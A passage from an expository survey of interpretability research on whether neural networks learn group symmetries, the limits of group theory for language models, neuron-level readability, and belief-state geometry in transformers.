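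They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't already built into their architecture. The pooling network's success with rotations shows that a conventional network can still generalise well without such a mechanism.

### When the features can change

The infinite-width theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, as in the lazy regime. The networks that learned modular addition changed their features a great deal, so the theory does not describe them. Perin and Deny accept that networks might learn symmetries if their features change or if they are trained on other datasets. Their own finite networks could change their features and still failed, but they were tested only on MNIST.

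Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, studied the non-neural method that Mallinar and colleagues had earlier shown to grok. This method is also a form of kernel regression, but adjusts its measure of similarity after every fit. Trained on a random half of the addition table modulo 61, it correctly predicted the other half. The features it learned reflected the task's symmetries, which include swapping the two numbers, and adding 1 to one while subtracting 1 from the other. A kernel method that adjusts its measure of similarity can therefore learn a symmetry from data.

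Whether it did so depended on which pairs were missing. Tomàs and colleagues trained it on every pair except the 61 doubles, such as 5 + 5. Those pairs make up 98% of the table, but accuracy on the doubles was close to zero. That training set is itself symmetric, because for every pair (a, b) it also contains (b, a). Removing one more pair at random broke the symmetry, and accuracy rose to 98%. With a different kernel, it took about 200 removals to get above 90%. Removing pairs together with their mirror images never helped. A symmetric training set can therefore prevent a method from finding the symmetry it needs, even when the set is nearly complete.

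Transformers have done better when training includes transformed examples of every class. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional objects, each described by a set of points, using several randomly transformed copies of each object. The transformers learned to ignore shifts, rotations or changes of scale from relatively few copies. Combinations of these took more copies, and distortions that change angles were the hardest. When trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones, the transformers stayed largely invariant, and on rotations they came close to PointNet, a network designed for such data.

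Attention can ignore rotations in a simple way. A head scores two points by a product xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where the matrix B combines its query and key weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the points, which stays the same when both rotate together. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a dot product of 5, and so do (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), the same points after a quarter turn. In the trained transformers, attention hardly changed when an object rotated. With shifted objects, attention concentrated on a single point, and its output tended to have the opposite direction to the residual stream. This would happen if the network subtracted the position of a landmark to get relative positions, which a shift does not change.

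Santos-Escriche and colleagues confirmed that networks containing only the relevant parts could learn these invariances, but left causal interventions on the trained networks to future work. Their test is also easier than Perin and Deny's in one respect, because it extends the range of a transformation that was applied to every class in training and doesn't require the network to transfer a transformation from one class to another.

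### Letters whose meaning changes

In the modular-addition experiments, every number had its own token, so a model could learn a fixed position on a circle for each one. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *In-Context Algebra* by giving the tokens new meanings in every sequence. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "kb=i", each giving the product of two elements of a small group. The letter k could be the identity in one sequence and a reflection in the next, whereas a token in the permutation-tracking experiments always meant the same permutation. A sequence could also mix several groups, each with its own letters.

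The training groups were cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements and the symmetry groups of the triangle, square and pentagon. The main model, which had four layers, reached 99.4% accuracy on products where neither the product nor its reverse had occurred earlier in the sequence. This ability appeared abruptly during training. Larger groups required more facts.

The model was also nearly perfect on groups of eight elements that it had never trained on. Training had included only two of the five groups of that size, the cyclic group and the symmetries of the square. The model did well on semigroups, which are associative but may lack an identity and inverses. It did worse on quasigroups, which need not be associative but whose tables contain each element once in every row and column, and it failed on arbitrary operation tables. It had therefore learned something more general than a set of particular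 groups, but its success depended on regularities that groups have.

To identify these regularities, Todd and colleagues wrote programs for five possible methods. They calculated what share of the hard queries, where copying is impossible, each program could solve after trying the earlier ones. They also measured the model's accuracy on queries designed for each method.

| Method | Hard queries solved | Model's accuracy where the method applies |
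|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | none | 100% |
| Copy the reversed fact | none | 99% |
| Use the identity | 28.7% | 100% |
| Eliminate impossible answers | 39.1% | 97% |
| Combine facts by associativity | 16.9% | 60% |

One attention head does most of the copying. It finds an earlier occurrence of the same product, or of the reversed product if there is none, and raises the logit of the answer given there. More than 97% of the time, the head promotes the answer it attends to, even if that answer is wrong. Copying from the reversed product is useful when the two elements commute, but in a non-abelian group they may not, and the head copies the answer anyway.

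When a product involves the identity, another head raises the logits of both letters in the query, and the copying head lowers the logit of the letter that earlier facts have shown to be the identity, leaving the other letter as the right answer. Todd and colleagues tested this by moving the activations for an ordinary query towards those for identity queries, which made the two letters about equally likely. Adding a false fact that presented one of them as the identity then suppressed that letter.

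Elimination finds a product by ruling out every other letter in the group. Suppose a group has the letters k, m and r, and the sequence contains "mm=r" and "mk=m". Multiplying m by different letters must give different results, so "mr" can only be k. To do this, the model needs to track which letters belong to the group and which of them it can rule out. Todd and colleagues found a 32-dimensional subspace of the final layer's attention output that encoded the group's letters. When they patched it from one sequence into another, the answer changed as predicted in 99.8% of cases. Another such subspace encoded the letters to rule out.

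None of these methods requires sines, rotations or irreps. They use elementary facts that follow from the group axioms, not representation theory. The weak result for associativity is also evidence against a hidden calculation with matrices. Matrix multiplication is always associative, so a network that assigned matrices to the letters should answer queries that rely on associativity at least as accurately as others. In variants of the model that exceeded 90% accuracy overall, accuracy on these queries ranged from 52% to 88%. The good results on semigroups seem to conflict with this, since associativity is the only regularity that all semigroups share.

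The claim that group tasks lead to geometric solutions should therefore be limited to tasks where the symbols keep their meaning. The size of the groups may matter too. A group of ten elements has only 100 products, so 200 facts reveal much of its table and elimination often succeeds. S5 has 14,400 products, so the same number of facts would rarely narrow the answer down to one. The programs show only that a method could solve a query. The causal tests support copying, the identity rule and elimination, but they don't establish how often the model relies on each.

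### Commutativity, the identity and subgroups

The identity rule was easy to find in that model, but Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) could not find it in networks trained the usual way, on one group with fixed tokens. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, they trained MLPs and transformers on cyclic groups, permutation groups and the symmetry groups of polygons, then looked for signs of three concepts.

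Researchers tested for commutativity on cyclic groups by measuring how often a network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a, whether or not that answer is right. For comparison, they measured how often it gives the same answer to any two equal sums. In five transformers trained modulo 100, agreement between reversed pairs fell less in early training than agreement between equal sums in general, and it recovered sooner. The activations for reversed pairs were also more alike than those for other equal sums. When the researchers withheld every sum containing a particular number, agreement on those sums stayed above chance but never recovered. They conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, though not a robust one. Part of this commutativity comes from the transformer's architecture, which uses the same embedding for a number in either position.

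Kvinge and colleagues found no evidence that networks learn the identity as a general rule. Accuracy on sums with 0 rose in step with overall accuracy, and no network reliably applied the rule g + 0 = g to a number that was missing from training. They suggest that this is because training favours properties that simplify many cases, and the identity occurs in only 199 of the 10,000 sums modulo 100. Another possible reason is that the Fourier algorithm needs no special rule for 0. It treats 0 as one more point on the circle, and the angle-addition formulas give the right result.

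The test with missing numbers was also nearly impossible to pass. If a number never occurs in a training input, training doesn't teach the network which output matches that number's input token, unless the design ties the input and output weights together. A network could learn the identity rule perfectly and still be unable to output the number. The commutativity test avoids this problem because the network only has to give the same answer for both orders of the inputs.

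The evidence for subgroups came from linear probes that predict whether both inputs belong to a given subgroup. These probes were generally more accurate than probes for random sets of the same size, especially in later layers, but the results varied between runs. In transformers trained on S5, the probes detected the subgroup of even permutations when training took more than 100 epochs to converge, but not when it took 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that the slower runs, which resemble grokking, reach cleaner solutions.

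These probes may have detected irreps rather than subgroups. Each subgroup the paper names is the set of elements that some one-dimensional complex irrep maps to 1. For example, the sign irrep, which networks trained on S5 usually learn, maps only the even permutations to 1. A network that uses the sign of each input will therefore pass the probe even if it doesn't treat the even permutations as a group. Accuracy on products within a subgroup also never diverged from overall accuracy, so there was no sign that a network learned the subgroup first.

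### Measuring equivariance in a vision network

Wu and colleagues derived equivariance in both inputs from a formula for their networks. Nobody has such a formula for a large image classifier, so researchers have to measure how its features respond to transformed images. Gorton (2024) proposed a tool for this in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* and tried it on InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. Researchers already knew that this network has families of neurons that detect the same curve at different angles. As a curve turns, activity passes from one neuron to the next, although nothing in the network's design requires equivariance to rotation.

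A group crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder trained to take the activations at one point of an image and reconstruct the activations at the matching point in 32 versions of that image (16 rotations, each with and without a reflection). Each feature it learns therefore has 32 vectors, one for each version. Comparing these vectors reveals the feature's symmetry. For example, the vectors for a line repeat after half a turn, while those for a curve repeat only after a full turn.

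Gorton looked for families of features by reordering one feature's vectors as each rotation or reflection would, and recording the best match with another feature. The resulting clusters largely agreed with families that researchers had proposed by hand, and looked more distinct than clusters from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The comparison was mostly visual and covered one layer. The user also has to choose the group beforehand, so the method can only measure symmetries the user already suspects.

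Finding an equivariant family of detectors does not show that the network learned a general rule about rotation. Photographs contain edges and curves at many angles, so training could have produced each detector separately. The network might fail to recognise a whole object in a pose missing from its training data.

### Why some tests succeed and others fail

A network can fit every image in the rotated-digit data without relating the rotations of one digit to those of another. It can even learn that upright images are never 5s, which is true of every training image but will make it reject upright 5s. In-context algebra prevents this kind of solution, because an answer memorised for two letters is usually wrong in the next sequence. A network can therefore make progress only with methods that work for any letters.

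The architecture also has to be able to express the rule easily. Attention is good at checking whether two letters match, and when the input consists of coordinates, dot products, which rotations leave unchanged, take almost no extra work to compute. Rotating an image moves brightness values from pixel to pixel and rearranges the contents of its patches, so comparing patches gives no similar shortcut. This may be why a vision transformer failed on rotated digits while other small transformers coped with rotated objects, although the two experiments also differed in whether every class appeared in all kinds of poses.

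More varied training might make up for an incomplete class. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, models trained on sequences that mixed more groups tended to do better on the hard queries, even though their training loss was higher. Perin and Deny had only nine fully rotated digits to teach the rule. Under their formula, more digits would add competitors but no knowledge of rotation, though a network whose features change as it trains might respond differently. Repeating the experiment with hundreds of fully rotated classes would test this directly.

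## What group theory leaves unexplained in a language model

Sums, permutations, calendars and rotations all involve operations that one can undo, but most of what people ask of a language model does not. Nobody can reconstruct an article from its summary, and the answer to a question usually isn't something one can ask the same question about. Such tasks lack the inverses and the closed set of elements that a group requires, so the most obvious objection to the general claim is that groups cover only a small part of language.

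### Negation, mothers and capital cities

Negation comes closest to forming a group. In classical logic, negating a statement twice restores it, so "negate" and "do nothing" form a two-element group. English only partly follows this rule. "Not unhappy" is weaker than "happy", and something that is not hot may be lukewarm rather than cold. A model could still use a sign flip to decide whether "the door is not open" is true, and researchers could test for this by patching. But the flip would not explain how much each kind of negation changes the meaning.

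Family relations combine but have no inverses. The mother of someone's father is their paternal grandmother, and a chain of "mother" and "father" of any length picks out one ancestor. But two sisters have the same mother, so no operation leads from the mother back to the daughter we started from. "Child of" is not an inverse, because a woman's mother may have other children.

Group theory also doesn't explain how a language model recalls capital cities. The mapping from France to Paris can be reversed, but it can't be applied twice, because Paris has no capital. An operation that swaps every country with its capital does form a group, since doing it twice changes nothing. But pairing France with Lima and Peru with Paris would give the same two-element group, so the group contains none of the information the model has to recall.

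Models seem to store facts like the capital of France as associations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what individual neurons add to a model's output when it recalls a fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the authorship of one of the Gospels. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If models recall capitals the same way, they answer "Paris" because related concepts each contribute to that output, and there is no operation for a group representation to describe.

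### Structures without inverses

One reply is that groups are the wrong algebra for these cases. A monoid has an associative operation and an identity but doesn't need inverses. Chains of "mother" and "father" form a monoid, and so do assignments in a computer program. A category also drops the requirement that any two elements can be combined. It consists of objects and arrows between them, and one arrow can follow another only if it starts where the other ends. "Birthplace of" leads from people to cities, "country of" from cities to countries, and "capital of" from countries to cities. Applied in that order, they give the capital of the country where someone was born, but "capital of" can't directly follow "birthplace of".

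Monoids have led to some successful predictions. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem covers them, and the levels of difficulty that researchers derived from it were a fair guide to which kinds of assignment transformers struggle with. But without inverses, much of what made representation theory useful is lost. Take a memory cell with two possible values, and write its contents as the column (1, 0) or (0, 1). The operations "set to the first value" and "set to the second value" are then the matrices

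A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0)

B, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)

Both matrices send (1, −1) to zero, so both map the line through (1, −1) into itself. They have no other such line in common, so the space does not split into two parts that never mix. With a finite group, one shared line would guarantee a second, and the space would split. A monoid's matrices therefore don't always break down into a sum of irreducible parts, so a researcher no longer has a complete list of parts to look for.

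Category theory has so far been better at describing networks than at predicting what they learn. Some researchers propose it as a common language for neural network architectures, to connect the constraints a model must satisfy with the code that implements them. That proposal is about how networks are designed rather than what weights they learn in training. In the birthplace example, a category shows that the three relations can be combined, but not whether a model works through the steps or has memorised the result. Category theory does not yet seem to have predicted a shape in a language model's activations that researchers then found.

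### One network, several explanations

Even when the task is a group operation, other explanations may fit the network just as well. Consider a network whose inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and whose output is

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

A network that computes XOR on two bits outputs 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. It can be described as adding modulo 2, which is a group operation, as measuring the distance |a − b|, or as using one neuron to detect "a without b" and another to detect "b without a". All three descriptions are correct for the four possible inputs. The task never includes an input of 2, which would distinguish the first two descriptions because 2 + 0 is 0 modulo 2 but the distance is 2.

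Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. A researcher can find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, or start from a candidate algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its intermediate steps. Neither approach gave a unique answer in their experiments. With the first approach, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activations.

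Researchers who know a group's irreps usually start from a candidate algorithm, but a good match between it and the network doesn't exclude a rival, as the dispute over cosets and irreps showed. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that the field also lacks accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful, so researchers have no agreed way to choose between two explanations that fit.

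Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Two descriptions can each be partly right about one mechanism, and two sets of weights can differ only by a weight symmetry. Stricter tests can also separate explanations that pass the usual ones. That was the purpose of compact proofs, and Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that checks an explanation against several complementary criteria. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention we care about, it may not matter which one we use. But the objection weakens the step from finding irreps in a network to concluding that the network computes with them.

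### Tasks with known answers

Researchers who train a network on a group's multiplication table know the rule and the group's irreps beforehand, so their success may reflect their choice of task more than the nature of neural networks. Neel Nanda, who led the work that reverse-engineered the modular-addition network, calls real models "messy and ugly and cursed" in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He says that people often make the mistake of ignoring these models, even though they are what researchers ultimately want to understand.

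The usual defence of studying tasks with known answers is that they can reveal a faulty method. Networks with a prime modulus, for example, revealed the weakness of the coset interventions. The answers were also only partly known in advance. Researchers knew the right sums, but they had to discover the Fourier algorithm, and the Pizza algorithm came as a surprise after the Clock. The objection that the answers were already known is fairer for later studies, because by then researchers knew what kind of structure to expect.

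Calibrating a method on group tasks can't show how often it would detect symmetry where none exists, because each of these tasks contains a group. Measuring that requires small tasks with a different structure that is also known in advance.

### Reading neurons one at a time

Another possibility is that large models will become legible without any algebra. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons in modern models are readable on their own. Each neuron has two poles, because its positive and negative activations can mean different things. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts have spread from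 one concept to its neighbours. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

If he is right, researchers could find a model's parts by reading its neurons and would have less need for a theory that lists the parts in advance. But Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The Hindustan Times reports that he also doubts that reading neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning might matter in combination with others.

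The improvement is also hard to measure. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this figure is not comparable to the 90%. A closer comparison uses the same model as the 2023 project, GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from that model. The model hasn't changed, so most of that increase must come from better tools or different standards.

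The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes more limited claims. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, the paper reports that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

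However, larger models leave more neurons to combine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

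Algebra could still help explain how neurons work together. One could read each neuron in Llama's calendar circuit as a separate rule of thumb, and researchers needed the neurons' shared periods to see that they were computing a sum. By contrast, Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, a pattern with no obvious group structure. If individual neurons are readable, group theory would probably be useful only where many neurons carry out one regular operation.

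### A reader who has to guess the state

A rival structural account starts from what a model needs to know to predict the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai et al., 2024) treats the source of the text as a hidden Markov model, a machine that is always in one of several states that the reader can't see. At each step, the machine emits a token that the reader does see and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

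The introductory example is a machine that cycles through three states in the order 0, 1, R. State 0 always emits a 0, state 1 always emits a 1, and state R emits either digit with equal probability. The output is therefore 0, 1, a random digit, 0, 1, another random digit, and so on.

Suppose a reader knows all this but starts reading at an unknown point, so that each state is equally likely. The first token is a 1. State 0 could not have emitted it. State 1 always would have, and the machine would now be in state R. State R would have done so half the time, and the machine would now be in state 0. The probabilities are therefore 2/3 for state R and 1/3 for state 0. If the next token is also a 1, only state R could have emitted it, so the machine is certainly in state 0. From then on, the reader always knows the state. The same reasoning gives seven possible beliefs in all:

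| Tokens read | State 0 | State 1 | State R | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In general, let T_x be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. If b is the row of current probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

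b T_x / (sum of the entries of b T_x)

Three of the beliefs in the table give the same prediction for the next token, but a good predictor can't treat them as one. After "1, 0", another 1 would put the machine in state R, and the token after that would be random. After "0, 1", another 1 would put it in state 0, and the token after that would always be 0. The model therefore has to keep track of distinctions that affect later tokens, even though it is trained only to predict the next one.

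Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues predict that a trained transformer's residual stream contains these points in the same arrangement, up to a linear transformation.

### Finding the triangle in a transformer

Seven points would be a weak test, so their main experiment used another machine, Mess3, with three states and three tokens. Each token maps the triangle of beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy. There are three copies after one token, nine after two, and so on, so the set of possible beliefs is a fractal. They chose an artificial source because it leads to a specific prediction that can fail. The calibration argument for toy tasks applies here too, and it doesn't require the known structure to be a group.

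They trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers on Mess3's output. They then fitted a linear regression from the final activations to the three probabilities, and the resulting points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The resemblance became sharper during training. As a control, they shuffled which belief belonged to which input and refitted the regression. This placed every activation at the center of the triangle, so the method doesn't automatically produce a fractal.

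A belief changes one token at a time, but attention processes all positions in parallel. Simplex, the research organisation that Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded, describes how a transformer handles this in a July 2025 progress report. The information an attention head copies from an earlier position can depend only on what is available there, so the head has to add up separate contributions instead of updating one belief in order. Simplex derived the shape that this restriction produces, which often differs considerably from the full fractal. The activations between the first attention layer and the MLP matched the restricted shape well, though not perfectly.

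The same derivation predicts attention patterns. The contribution of a token n places back involves the nth power of the matrix that moves the machine between states, so each eigenvector of that matrix is weighted by the nth power of its eigenvalue. With an eigenvalue of 0.85, the weight falls to about 0.2 after ten tokens.

The account also covers learning from context, since a reader of varied text has to work out which kind of source produced it. Simplex illustrates this with 29 coins whose probabilities of heads are evenly spaced from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose the coin being tossed is fair, but the reader doesn't know this. Before the first toss, the best prediction is 50% heads, with an expected loss of 1 bit. After one head, coins biased towards heads become more likely, and the prediction rises to about 66%. The expected loss on the fair coin rises to about 1.07 bits and returns to 1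 only after many more tosses. Simplex also found this temporary rise in trained networks, and it was larger when training had included more coins.

### Why this account needs no group

Reading tokens in order means multiplying the matrices T_x, much as a group representation multiplies matrices for group elements, but the T_x don't need inverses. In the introductory example, state 0 never emits a 1, so T_1 has a row of zeros and no inverse. The beliefs after "1" and after "0, 1" are different, but another 1 turns both into certainty that the machine is in state 0, and no later token can restore the difference. Evidence can rule out possibilities, which a permutation can only rearrange. Sequences of tokens form a monoid, with the empty sequence as its identity, so algebra without inverses has led here to a detailed and successful prediction about activations.

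Groups reappear in special cases of belief tracking. If the observer knows the starting state and every token permutes the hidden states, tracking the belief means applying each permutation in turn to that state. If the states lie on a ring and the chance of moving between two of them depends only on their distance, the transition matrix is circulant and has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors.

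The evidence still comes from settings much simpler than language models. Shai and colleagues tested machines with a few states and tokens, while a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens and is not an optimal predictor. They showed where the beliefs lie in the activations, but not that the network moves between them by the update rule. Showing that the network's predictions depend on the fractal would also require an intervention, not just a regression.

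The account's generality is also a weakness. Some hidden Markov model can produce any given collection of token sequences, and infinitely many others can produce the same one. A researcher can't predict a shape without knowing the hidden states, and nobody knows them for ordinary text. Simplex has since widened the range of possible shapes. It trained networks on sources that would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states but only a few states of a more general kind, similar to those in quantum theory. The networks, which ran on ordinary computers, represented the more general states. This makes the account more flexible but harder to refute when the source is unknown.

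Group theory also explains little about how a model recalls facts such as the capital of France. A good predictor's internal state has to differ depending on whether the text has mentioned France or Peru, but that doesn't explain how the weights map France to Paris.
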